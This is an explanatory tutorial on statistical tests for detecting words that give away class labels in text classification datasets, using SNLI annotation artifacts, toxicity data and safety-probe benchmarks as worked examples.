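# Statistical tests for words that predict class labels in text classification datasets

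## Why a word can give away a label

Text classification assigns each text one label from a fixed set, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or "positive" or "negative" for a film review. The programs that do this, called classifiers, usually learn from a labelled dataset, a collection of texts already labelled, mostly by people. In many such datasets, certain words appear far more often with one label than with the others. A word-label association is a difference between how often a label occurs among the examples containing a word and how often it occurs in the whole dataset. Some associations reflect the task itself, while others are artifacts, which come from how people collected the data. Statistical tests find both kinds by counting, but telling them apart takes further work.

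During training, a classifier predicts a label for each text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the label in the dataset and adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to reduce the error. The classifier can learn any pattern that reduces the error. If most of the negative reviews in a travel dataset happen to concern one airline, putting a large weight on the airline's name may reduce the error about as much as recognizing complaints would.

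Developers usually check a classifier by splitting the data at random, training on one part and measuring accuracy on the other, the test set. This catches a classifier that has merely memorised its training texts, but not one that relies on an artifact, because a random split puts the artifact into both parts. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, showed the effect with a small network trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned positions. Rules based on position, size or shape can all succeed on pictures with the original layout, so testing on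 such pictures cannot show which rule the network uses. The same problem occurs in real applications. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for example by a metal token on the scan, and did well because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

### The inference task and the making of SNLI

Much of the research on word-label associations concerns natural language inference (NLI). A system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, which is labeled "neutral". For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", and is neutral toward "Some puppies are running to catch a stick". The label describes a relation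 between the two sentences, so the hypothesis alone should reveal little or nothing about it.

These sentences come from the instructions for the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), for years one of the standard datasets in the field. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues built it with about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks (*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, 2015). A worker saw the caption of a photo, but not the photo, and wrote three new captions: one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The original caption became the premise and the new ones the hypotheses. The corpus has 570,152 pairs, spread almost evenly over the three labels because workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind for every caption.

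Workers who have to write a definitely false caption for one photo after another soon find that some sentences work nearly every time. Most of the original captions describe people doing something. "Nobody" denies that there are any people, and "sleeping" rules out almost any activity. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, listed ten words that strongly marked contradiction in SNLI. Three of them referred to sleep and four to absence or negation ("Nobody", "alone", "no" and "empty"). All 52 occurrences of "Nobody" they counted were in contradictions. In a larger part of the corpus, Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, counted 592 occurrences, 93% of them in contradictions.

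For the other two labels, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) report in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that workers wrote entailed captions by replacing a specific word with a general one ("dog" with "animal"), and neutral captions by adding a purpose ("because") or a detail that the premise does not settle ("tall"). The researchers suspect that the instructions primed the workers, since the example about the dogs contains both "animals" and "outdoors", and "outdoors" is one of the strongest marks of entailment in the corpus. The example of a false caption also fits this suspicion, since it contains "couch", a word that Proebsting and Poliak found mostly in contradictions.

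The usual quality checks could not have found these artifacts. Bowman and colleagues had four more workers label about a tenth of the pairs, and for 98% of those pairs, at least three of the five people involved agreed on a label. They also kept each caption within a single part of the split, so that no premise appeared in both training and test data. Both precautions worked, but a contradiction that begins with "Nobody" is still correctly labeled. Gururangan and colleagues point out that an artifact doesn't make any single example wrong. It is a fault in the mix of examples, so only counts over many of them reveal it.

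Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, compared SNLI with SICK, an older NLI dataset that also derives from photo captions. Researchers produced SICK's sentences by applying hand-written rules to existing ones, so nobody had to invent a false caption. A simple classifier that saw only the words of the hypothesis did much better on SNLI than always guessing the most common label, but no better than that on SICK. This supports the explanation that words give away labels in SNLI because of the writing task rather than the subject matter. However, SICK has only 4,500 training pairs, less than a hundredth of SNLI's number, so a weak association would have been harder to learn from it.

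### The terms of a significance test

Suppose an auditor has 600 hypotheses, 200 under each label, and finds "nobody" in 12 of them. The invented counts below form a contingency table, which sorts the hypotheses by label and by whether they contain the word.

| | Contradiction | Entailment or neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "nobody" | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Does not contain it | 191 | 397 | 588 |
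| Total | 200 | 400 | 600 |

Nine of the 12 hypotheses with the word are contradictions, so the conditional label probability p(l|w), for a label l and a word w, is 9/12, or 0.75. The base rate, the share of all examples that carry the label, is 200/600, or about 0.33. The gap looks large, but with only 12 examples, some gap would turn up by chance alone.

To judge whether luck could explain nine contradictions among the 12 examples containing "nobody", the auditor starts with a null hypothesis, which is usually the assumption that there is no effect. (The term is unrelated to the hypotheses in NLI.) Here the null hypothesis is that "nobody" has no connection with the label, so each example had a one-in-three chance of being a contradiction, and the expected number of contradictions is four. The probability of nine or more is 2,049/531,441, or about 0.004. This is the p-value, the probability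 of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. If the word had occurred only four times, with three contradictions, p(l|w) would still be 0.75, but the p-value would be 0.11, and luck would be a reasonable explanation.

The significance level is a threshold for the p-value, often 0.05 or 0.01, which the auditor sets in advance. If the p-value falls below it, the result counts as statistically significant and the auditor rejects the null hypothesis. The level limits how often this procedure would reject a true null hypothesis over many repetitions. *ASA President’s Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* advises that a threshold should depend on the goals of the study and the consequences of a wrong decision. An auditor who will read every flagged example can accept more false alarms than one who will delete flagged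 examples automatically.

People often misread p-values, including people who teach them. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to statisticians, and found widespread misunderstanding in all groups. A common error is to take the p-value for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. In the invented example, 0.004 is the chance of getting counts at least this extreme if "nobody" were unconnected with the label, not the chance that it is unconnected.

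A small p-value does not mean a large effect, as Wasserstein and Lazar stress on behalf of the American Statistical Association in *The ASA Statement on p-Values*. With enough data, even a tiny difference becomes significant, and SNLI is large enough for this to happen. In *Dissecting vocabulary biases datasets through statistical testing and automated data augmentation*, Nguyen (2023) counted the labels that went with common subjects and verbs in SNLI's training hypotheses. When "sitting" was the main verb, 54.5% of the hypotheses were contradictions, against a base rate of 33.4%. When "man" was the subject, 35.1% were contradictions. That difference would hardly help anyone guess a label, yet its p-value was 0.000000006.

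### Two senses of bias

In this field, "bias" often means an association that lets a classifier predict the label for the wrong reason. The word "nobody" is a bias of SNLI in this sense, though it does not harm any particular group. Social bias concerns how a dataset or model treats groups of people, and SNLI has that too. In *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017) looked for hypothesis words associated with particular premise words. They found that workers who read a caption about women were disproportionately likely to write about gossip and husbands. These associations are between words, and they need not help a classifier predict a label.

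Both senses apply when the word that predicts the label names a group. The best-known example is toxic comment detection. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) found the word "gay" in 3% of the toxic comments in a dataset from Wikipedia's discussion pages, but in only 0.5% of all comments in the dataset. A comment with the word was about six times as likely to be toxic as the average comment, and early classifiers trained on the data gave high toxicity scores to the sentence "I am a gay man". Dixon and colleagues distinguish this unintended bias in the model from unfairness, which depends on how people use the scores. A website that deletes high-scoring comments would make it harder to discuss gay life, while one that only moves them to the front of a review queue might publish them sooner than other comments.

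### From the 2018 papers to now

Researchers had doubts about SNLI's hypotheses before 2018, and a student's course project had already found that they revealed the labels. Three groups published the finding at about the same time in 2018. Gururangan and colleagues, Poliak and colleagues, and Tsuchiya each trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone (a partial-input baseline) and got 67%, 69% and 63% of SNLI's test labels right, while always guessing the most common label gets 34%. Poliak and colleagues examined ten NLI datasets and did better than such guessing on six. One of the six was MultiNLI, the successor to SNLI, whose greater variety had reduced the problem but not removed it. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, had gathered its 433,000 examples from ten genres of speech and writing.

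Tsuchiya's paper states the null hypothesis the wrong way round. Its null hypothesis is that the hypothesis sentence determines the label, and a significant result counts as a failure to reject it. The usual null hypothesis would be that the classifier does no better than constant guessing, and the SNLI result rejects that overwhelmingly.

The 2018 papers ranked suspicious words by how strongly they were associated with a label, and used cut-offs or smoothing to keep rare words from dominating the lists. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) later applied a formal significance test to every word in the SNLI vocabulary and found many more associated words than the earlier rankings had suggested.

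Replacing the crowd workers with language models has not helped, at least with the models of 2023. Proebsting and Poliak gave SNLI's instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B and trained classifiers on the hypotheses the models wrote. These classifiers predicted between 86% and 96% of the labels correctly from the hypothesis alone, compared with 72% for the human-written originals. In GPT-4's hypotheses, "swimming" signals a contradiction much as "nobody" does in the originals. It appears more than 16,000 times, 92% of them in contradictions. Work on the older datasets also continues, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still starts from a model that reads only the hypothesis.

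### The order of an audit

An auditor first tests whether the vocabulary as a whole predicts the label, which shows whether there is much to look for, and then tests single words to find which ones predict it. Because a p-value does not measure the strength of an association, the auditor measures that separately, then corrects for the number of tests. Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words. At a significance level of 0.01, that many tests would produce up to 280 false positives on average even if no word were associated with a label. Someone who knows the task then has to judge which of the remaining words are biases. A trained model may not use a word that the tests flag, so the auditor checks the model's behaviour before changing the dataset or the training.

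## Testing whether the vocabulary as a whole predicts the label

To test the whole vocabulary at once, the auditor trains a simple classifier to predict labels from the words in each text, scores it on texts it has not seen, and compares the score with chance. If the classifier clearly beats chance, word use differs between the labels.

### Bag-of-words classifiers and partial inputs

A bag-of-words classifier takes as input the number of times each vocabulary word occurs in a text. It ignores word order, so "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" give the same input. Many audits weight the counts by TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency), which multiplies a word's count in a text by the logarithm of N/n, where N is the total number of texts and n is the number that contain the word. In the invented set of 600 hypotheses, 12 contain "nobody", so each occurrence has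 a weight of ln(600/12), or about 3.9. If 500 of them contained "a", its weight would be only ln(600/500), or about 0.18. The weighting reduces the influence of common words relative to rare ones and doesn't use the labels.

A linear classifier, such as logistic regression, then learns one number per word, adds up the numbers for the words in a text, and turns the sum into a probability. Auditors often add pairs of neighbouring words to the vocabulary, so that "not good" can count differently from "good".

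A modern language model would usually score higher, but a simple classifier's result is easier to interpret. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, an audit of a widely used fake news dataset, explains the choice of a simple classifier.

The linear model in this 2026 study has one weight per word, so readers can see how each word affects its predictions, and it gives the same result on every run. The model cannot draw sophisticated inferences, so if it gets a near-perfect score, a larger model's high score on the same dataset is no evidence of understanding.

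If a task involves two texts, the auditor can also hide one of them, as researchers did in 2018 when they trained classifiers on SNLI's hypotheses alone. This partial-input baseline can use a bag of words or a model such as BERT. Because BERT takes word order into account, its score on the hypotheses reflects more than their vocabulary. In a task with a single text, such as rating film reviews, there may be nothing to hide, and the words ought to predict the label anyway.

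### Comparing the score with chance

A classifier with thousands of words as features can fit almost any labels in its training data, even random ones, so only its score on held-out data shows whether the vocabulary predicts the label. Auditors often use five-fold cross-validation. They divide the data into five parts (folds), train on four and score on the fifth, and repeat until each fold has been the test set.

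The chance level is not always obvious. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested safety classifiers on a Polish benchmark in which 97% of the texts have the label "crime". A program that gave every text only that label would score 0.910 out of 1 on micro F1, a common measure of accuracy.

Permuting the labels gives the right comparison for any dataset and any measure. The auditor shuffles the labels among the texts, which breaks any connection between words and labels but keeps the number of texts under each label, then retrains and rescores the classifier. Suppose that four of 999 shuffles score at least as high as the real labels. The p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005, because the real labelling counts as one of the possible arrangements. If words and labels were unconnected, the real score would be no more likely than any other to rank near the top.

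*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) analyses a closely related test. A two-sample test checks whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution. Here the sets could be the words of contradictions and the words of entailments. The researcher mixes equal numbers from both sets, splits the mixture at random, trains a classifier on one part to tell the sets apart, and measures its accuracy on the other. If the distributions are the same, a text holds no information about which set it came from, so the classifier should be right about half the time, whatever rule it has learned. On 1,000 test texts, its accuracy would then exceed 52.6% by chance only about 5% of the time.

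This argument holds however accurate the classifier is. A poor classifier may miss a real difference, but it will not raise more false alarms than the significance level allows. Lopez-Paz and Oquab checked this on papers from a machine learning conference. At a significance level of 0.01, their small neural network distinguished papers on Bayesian inference from papers on neuroscience in essentially all of 500 trials, with 394 test papers. When both sets consisted of papers on Bayesian inference, it raised a false alarm in 0.2% of trials. The words that marked the Bayesian papers included "markov" and "carlo", which are not artifacts.

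The chance of detecting a real difference, called the power of the test, depends on the classifier's accuracy and the number of test texts. For a classifier whose true accuracy is 50% plus ε, Lopez-Paz and Oquab derive the approximation

power ≈ Φ((ε√n − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²)),

where n is the number of test texts, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is 1.645 for a significance level of 0.05. With a true accuracy of 52%, the power is about 35% for 1,000 test texts and 99% for 10,000. A larger test set leaves fewer texts for training, however, which may lower the accuracy. Cross-validation eases this conflict by using every text for both purposes, but its training sets overlap, so the coin-toss calculation is no longer exact and permutation is safer.

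A word can also be associated with the label without improving a classifier's accuracy. If 10% of comments are toxic and a certain word raises the probability to 40%, "not toxic" is still the best guess. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) therefore proposes a test that uses the predicted probabilities instead of accuracy.

Many audits report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which also avoids the problem. It is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example, such as a toxic comment, higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, no matter how rare the positive examples are.

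### Keeping related examples together

The coin-toss calculation assumes that texts are independent, but many datasets contain groups of related texts. If 200 prompts come from one template and share a label, a random split puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set. The classifier can then predict the label from the template's wording, even if those words would predict nothing in a new source. The auditor should therefore keep all texts from the same template, conversation or source in one fold. If all texts in a group share a label, the auditor must also permute labels between groups rather than between individual texts.

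In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) excluded one dataset from their audit because it had a single template and they found 53.6% label leakage between its training and test data.

The effect of grouping varies. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, studied programs that judge whether a described case breaks a given rule. In one benchmark, 68% of the test cases shared a rule with a training case. Removing this overlap left the overall AUROC of their own detector at about 0.96, but in fundamental rights, one of the 20 areas of regulation, it fell from 0.909 to 0.731.

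The choice of training data can matter even more. When Sadhu and colleagues cross-validated a bag-of-words classifier within the test set of DynaBench, another compliance benchmark, it reached an AUROC of 0.982. When they trained it on the benchmark's training set instead, it did little better than chance on the same test texts. The words in the test set predicted its labels, but a model trained in the ordinary way would not have learned that pattern. An auditor who wants to know whether models can use shortcuts to score well on a benchmark should run both versions.

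### Hypotheses from crowd workers and language models

Proebsting and Poliak used a third of the premises in SNLI's training set to compare SNLI with hypotheses from language models. Each version of the dataset had 133,629 training pairs and 6,525 evaluation pairs.

They trained two hypothesis-only classifiers, BERT and Naive Bayes, on each version. Naive Bayes is a bag-of-words method that estimates how common each word is under each label and combines the words as if they occurred independently. An earlier version of the paper, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), lists the accuracies. Chance accuracy is about 33%.

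| Who wrote the hypotheses | Naive Bayes | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | 64% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 86% |
| Llama 2 | 85% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 96% |

Even the lowest figure is about 50 standard errors above chance, so a p-value adds nothing. Naive Bayes comes within 8 points of BERT on every version, which suggests that most of the hypotheses' information about the label comes from their vocabulary.

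Faulty labels do not explain the high scores. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each version and agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels, a higher share than for any other version, including the original. Although GPT-4 followed the instructions best, the labels of its hypotheses were the easiest to guess.

Many of the clues are also the same as in SNLI. Naive Bayes trained on the SNLI workers' hypotheses got 82% on GPT-4's hypotheses, compared with 64% on the workers' own. When trained on GPT-4's hypotheses, it got only 51% on SNLI. Some of the workers' clues seem to appear in GPT-4's hypotheses too, but far more regularly.

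To find the words responsible, Proebsting and Poliak listed those with a conditional label probability of at least 0.8 and sorted them by frequency. The table shows some of these words, how often each one occurs, and the share of its occurrences that carry the label.

| Who wrote the hypotheses | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | "Humans" (95% of 128) | "tall" (85% of 418) | "sleeping" (84% of 1,747) |
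| Mistral 7B | "There" (99% of 16,707) | "may" (98% of 3,815) | "bench" (87% of 8,545) |
| Llama 2 | "outdoors" (93% of 2,390) | "Someone" (100% of 4,092) | "celebrity" (92% of 2,359) |
| GPT-4 | "outdoors" (97% of 8,182) | "friends" (94% of 3,439) | "pool" (91% of 14,638) |

The percentages are similar for people and models, but the words' frequencies differ. "Sleeping" occurs in about 3% of the workers' contradictions, while "pool" occurs in roughly 30% of GPT-4's. Some of the words come from the instructions, such as "someone", which appears in the prompt's example of a neutral hypothesis.

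Proebsting and Poliak also trained Naive Bayes on just ten words, which they chose from the training data with a chi-squared test of association between word and label. Its accuracy was more than 60% on each model's hypotheses. On SNLI, ten words barely beat always guessing the most common label, although the full vocabulary gave 64%. The clues in SNLI are spread over many words, each of which helps with only a few examples.

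### Safety datasets

Wu and Wei examined 26 public labelled datasets used to train and test programs that detect harmful requests, toxic comments or attempts to manipulate a model. They wanted to know how the performance of safety probes grows with more data. A safety probe is a small classifier that works from a language model's internal activations. They trained a TF-IDF classifier on single words and word pairs, using five folds grouped by each dataset's own key, such as a conversation or template number. This produced a usable score for 14 datasets. The other 12 had fewer than five usable folds or no score at all.

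The AUROC was between 0.70 and 1.00 on all 14 datasets. Wu and Wei conclude that a bag of words separates the labels of each dataset. That is fair near the top of the range, but at 0.70 the classifier wrongly ranks 30% of the pairs of texts with different labels. With only 32 labelled examples, one type of probe also reached at least 0.90 on half of the datasets. Wu and Wei considered such data too easy for their purpose and built their own from pairs of nearly identical texts.

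Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, got similar scores with a TF-IDF classifier limited to 10,000 words and word pairs. Its AUROC was 0.98 for jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), 0.90 for toxicity, 0.87 for content moderation and 0.83 for sentiment. Their probe, transferred from one language model to another, scored lower on jailbreaking (0.93) but much higher on sentiment (0.97). Lee and Kondor attribute the sentiment gap to phrases such as "not bad", whose meaning depends on how the words combine.

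Lee and Kondor then removed every test example that contained any of the 50 most predictive words. For toxicity, the AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.75, so the classifier had relied heavily on those words but not only on them. For jailbreaking, no positive examples remained. They take this as a sign that a small vocabulary defines the category in that dataset. Prompt length may explain part of this result, since a long prompt is more likely to contain at least one word from any list.

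Testing parts of the input separately can show which part predicts the label. On SafePyramid, a benchmark that pairs conversations with rules, Sadhu and colleagues got an AUROC of at least 0.90 from the rule alone and exactly 0.50 from the conversation alone, so the label depended largely on which rule the conversation was paired with. On AIReg-Bench, which human experts labelled, the document alone gave an AUROC of 0.957, so expert labelling does not prevent the problem.

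Sadhu and colleagues judged four of seven compliance benchmarks unfit for testing whether a detector takes the rule into account. They called another clean, although a bag-of-words model reached 0.802 on it, because they were asking whether the benchmark left room for a detector to do better than that model. An auditor looking for word-label associations would still have plenty to investigate in that benchmark.

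### How to read a high or low score

A high score does not show which words are responsible, or whether they are a problem. The name of the website that the toxic comments came from raises the AUROC in the same way as an insult, although only the insult is a legitimate sign of a toxic comment. The clue may also be something other than a particular word, such as the length of the text, which alone gave Sadhu and colleagues an AUROC of 0.566 in one compliance dataset.

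Low scores are harder to interpret, because the classifier may have had too little data. Lee and Kondor's sentiment classifier scored 0.54, close to chance, with 25 labelled examples and 0.71 with 500, although the texts contained the same clues in both cases. *Forgotten Words* (2026), a study of dementia detection from speech, treats a weak TF-IDF score as a sign that the task requires context, but too little data could also explain the score.

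A strong association can also be too rare to affect the overall score. In the invented dataset, nine of the 12 hypotheses containing "nobody" are contradictions, compared with four expected by chance. A classifier that learned this association would gain about five correct answers out of 600. The total typically varies by 11 or 12 in either direction by chance, so the test of the whole vocabulary would probably not detect the association, although the word's own p-value is 0.004.

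A chance-level score is conclusive only when the dataset's design guarantees it. Sadhu and colleagues built a benchmark in which every rule and every scenario appears exactly twice, once with each label. For example, one rule sets a limit of $1,000 for retail bank accounts and $5,000 for institutional ones, and its counterpart swaps the limits. Whether an account with $2,500 complies depends on the combination of rule and account type, so no single word can be associated with the label. The TF-IDF classifier therefore scored 0.500, while a language model that reasoned step by step reached 0.849 on a sample of the same cases.

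## Testing a single word for association with a label

To find out which words predict the label, the auditor makes a contingency table for each word and tests whether the word and the label are associated. The result depends on how the auditor counts and which test they choose.

### What to count

The auditor can count either the examples that contain a word or every occurrence of the word. Gardner and colleagues removed punctuation, split the text at spaces and counted every occurrence, so a hypothesis containing "dog" twice added two to its count. The tests treat those two occurrences as independent evidence, although they necessarily have the same label. This makes little difference to most words in SNLI, where the sentences are short. In a collection of web comments, however, a single toxic comment that repeated an insult 50 times would count as much as 50 comments that each used it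 once. Counting examples avoids this problem, and Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) do so in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, recording only whether each example contains the word.

If the task involves two texts, the auditor must also choose whether to count words in one or both. Poliak and colleagues counted words in the hypotheses only, while Serrano and colleagues counted them anywhere in the premise-hypothesis pair. Counting the hypotheses separately shows more clearly what the workers wrote. In SNLI, every premise comes with one hypothesis for each label, so words in the premises occur about equally often under all three labels, and including them dilutes the associations in the hypotheses. Suppose "cat" is in 100 hypotheses, 84 of them contradictions, and in 100 premises, each of which belongs to three pairs. If no pair has the word on both sides, p(l|w) for contradiction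 is 0.84 in the hypotheses alone but 184/400, or 0.46, over whole pairs.

The base rate can be uniform, meaning one divided by the number of labels, or it can be the label's observed rate in the dataset. The observed rate is safer because a uniform rate can produce false positives when the labels aren't equally common. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Wu, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) uses a uniform rate of 1/3 for SNLI and MultiNLI, which is harmless because their labels are almost equally common. In *FinNLI* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2025), an inference dataset built from financial documents, 1,361 of the 3,304 test examples, or 41%, are entailments. If a word occurred in 400 of these examples and exactly 41% of them were entailments, it would have no association with the label, but its entailment rate would still be 3.3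 standard errors above 1/3.

Tokenisation, the rule for splitting text into words, determines which forms share a count. Poliak and colleagues kept capital letters, so their list for one dataset separates "Children" (22 occurrences) from "children" (15). Serrano and colleagues converted everything to lower case. Neither approach combines related forms such as "sleeping", "asleep" and "sleeps". In Poliak and colleagues' list for SNLI, these occur 108, 43 and 20 times, and between 88% and 95% of the occurrences of each are in contradictions. Merging them would give one well-supported association instead of three weaker ones, but could also hide a difference between forms. Serrano and colleagues caution that splitting at spaces suits English, and that results might look very different in languages with several reasonable ways to divide a text.

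Most audits ignore words below some minimum count. Poliak and colleagues required five occurrences, and Serrano and colleagues required 100 for the words whose labels they wanted to balance. At a base rate of 1/3, a word needs at least five occurrences to be significant at the 0.01 level, because the lowest possible p-value is (1/3)⁴, or 0.012, with four occurrences and 0.004 with five. Leaving out words that could never reach significance reduces the number of tests without losing any significant results, but a minimum of 100 also leaves out words that an auditor might want to see.

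Removing very common words, known as stop words, is riskier because it can remove useful evidence. Serrano and colleagues left stop words out of their list of the words most associated with each label because they occur so often that they tend to get high scores. But in Gardner and colleagues' analysis, the two highest-scoring words for neutral hypotheses were "for" and "to", which fit the workers' habit of making a caption neutral by adding a purpose. A standard list of stop words would have removed both.

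The same tests work for any feature that an example either has or lacks, including a pair of words. Gardner and colleagues tested pairs of verbs and prepositions in a grammar task. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the phrase starting with "with" attaches to the verb, while in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs" it attaches to the noun. If "with" nearly always attached to the verb after "ate", a program could get the answer without using the word "forks" or "meatballs". Wu and colleagues tested single words and neighbouring words, along with features such as the length of the hypothesis and its overlap with the premise. Magomere and colleagues added the number of financial terms. Pairs can reveal patterns that single words miss, but there are many more of them and most are rare, so the choice of test matters more.

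### The z-test and the model behind it

Gardner and colleagues derived their test from a simple model of how people might bias a dataset. It assumes two equally common labels, say positive and negative, and a supply of film reviews in which the word "amazing" is unrelated to the label. A person draws reviews one at a time and keeps each one unless it is negative and contains "amazing", in which case the person rejects it with probability r and draws another. Gardner and colleagues regard the model as a rough approximation of the outcome of many kinds of human bias, not as a description of how people really build datasets.

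The bias in the finished dataset follows from the rejection probability. Let f be the share of reviews in the supply that contain "amazing". On any draw, the chance of a positive review with the word is f/2, and the person always keeps it. The chance of a negative review with the word is also f/2, but the person keeps it only with probability 1 − r. Among the reviews with the word in the finished dataset, the ratio of positive to negative is therefore 1 to 1 − r, and the probability that such a review is positive is

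p = 1/(1 + (1 − r)) = 1/(2 − r).

The frequency f cancels out. If the person never rejects a review, p is 0.5. It rises to 0.53 for r = 0.1, to 0.67 for r = 0.5 and to 1 for r = 1. Collecting more reviews in the same way makes the bias easier to detect but leaves p unchanged.

The auditor does not know p but can calculate p̂, the share of positive reviews among the n reviews that contain the word. If these reviews are independent, the variance of p̂ is p(1 − p)/n, which equals (1 − r)/(2 − r)² divided by n. The formula in Gardner and colleagues' conference paper squares the fraction (1 − r)/(2 − r)², apparently by mistake, which would halve the standard error when r = 0. The test uses the correct variance, so the mistake does not affect it.

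The null hypothesis is r = 0, so that p equals the base rate p0. When n is large, p̂ approximately follows a normal distribution, and the auditor can measure its distance from the base rate in standard errors:

z = (p̂ − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0)/n).

The test is one-sided because rejecting negative reviews can only raise the share of positive ones. A z-score above 2.33 is significant at the 0.01 level.

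For SNLI, Gardner and colleagues set p0 to 1/3. Their derivation covers only two labels but extends to three. If a worker rejects each of the other two labels with probability r, the ratio becomes 1 to 2(1 − r), so p = 1/(3 − 2r).

The word "nobody" shows how large a z-score can get. Serrano and colleagues found it in the premise or hypothesis of 2,381 of SNLI's 549,367 training examples, and 2,368 of those were contradictions. The observed share p̂ is 0.9945. The standard error is √((1/3)(2/3)/2,381), or 0.00966, so

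z = (0.9945 − 0.3333)/0.00966 ≈ 68.

In the three-label model, this corresponds to workers rejecting "nobody" 99.7% of the time when the label was not contradiction. Serrano and colleagues found only 13 exceptions in the whole training set. That is hard to reconcile with Proebsting and Poliak's figure of 93% for a third of the premises, which implies about 41 exceptions in 592 occurrences. Smoothing or a different way of counting may explain the gap, but the association is very strong either way.

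The z-score combines the size of a deviation with the amount of evidence for it. At a base rate of 1/3, a word that occurs 100 times needs a share of 44% to be significant at the 0.01 level, while a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only 34.4%. Words such as "for" and "to" can therefore score high with fairly small deviations. This matters for studies that rank words by z-score instead of testing them. Wu and colleagues pick the features with the highest z-scores for each label, and Magomere and colleagues do the same with the top 20. Ranking this way doesn't need a significance threshold, but it favours common words over rare words with stronger associations.

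### The exact binomial test

The normal distribution is only an approximation here. The exact calculation uses the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of successes in n independent trials. If k of the n examples with the word carry the label, the one-sided p-value is

P(K ≥ k) = Σ C(n, j) p0ʲ (1 − p0)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples out of n. The null hypothesis is the same as for the z-test: each example with the word has probability p0 of carrying the label. For "nobody" in the invented dataset, this formula gives the earlier p-value of 0.004, or 0.0039 before rounding. The z-test gives z = 3.06 and a p-value of 0.0011, less than a third of the exact value.

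*Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence* (Dunning, 1993) uses the common rule that the normal approximation works well enough when np0(1 − p0) is greater than 5. The rule requires more examples for rarer labels: 23 at a base rate of 1/3, 56 at 10%, and 506 at 1%.

The error can be very large below these limits. Suppose that 1% of comments are toxic and that a word occurs in ten comments, two of them toxic. The z-score is 6.0, which gives a p-value of about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. The exact p-value is 0.004, more than five million times as large. Dunning gives an example in which a word has an expected count of 0.01 in a text of 100 words. The exact probability of seeing it at least once is about 0.01, and the normal approximation understates it by a factor of more than 10²⁰.

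Even when the rule is satisfied, the approximation is less accurate for very small p-values. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words, so they required a p-value below 0.01/28,000, or about 3.6 × 10⁻⁷. For a word that occurs 30 times, 23 of them under one label with a base rate of 1/3, np0(1 − p0) is 6.7, which satisfies the rule. The z-test gives a p-value of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, below the threshold, but the exact p-value is 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, about six times as large and above the threshold.

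The binomial test treats the base rate as known, which is reasonable when the designers of a dataset fixed the shares of the labels in advance. If the auditor instead estimates the base rate from the same data, the estimate includes the examples with the word, so the test partly compares those examples with themselves. The effect is negligible for a word in 1% of the examples but not for a word in half of them.

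### Pearson's chi-squared and the log-likelihood ratio

Pearson's chi-squared test uses the whole contingency table. Its null hypothesis is that the label is equally likely with and without the word. The expected count in each cell is the row total times the column total, divided by the number of examples. In the invented dataset, the expected counts are 4 and 8 for the hypotheses with "nobody", and 196 and 392 for those without it. With O for an observed count and E for an expected one, the test statistic is

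X² = Σ (O − E)²/E.

All four cells differ from their expected counts by 5, so X² is 25/4 + 25/8 + 25/196 + 25/392, or 9.57. If the null hypothesis is true and the counts are large, X² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. Its parameter, the degrees of freedom, is (rows − 1) × (columns − 1) for a contingency table, which is 1 here. The p-value of 0.002 covers deviations in both directions. Halving it gives 0.0010 for comparison with the one-sided tests.

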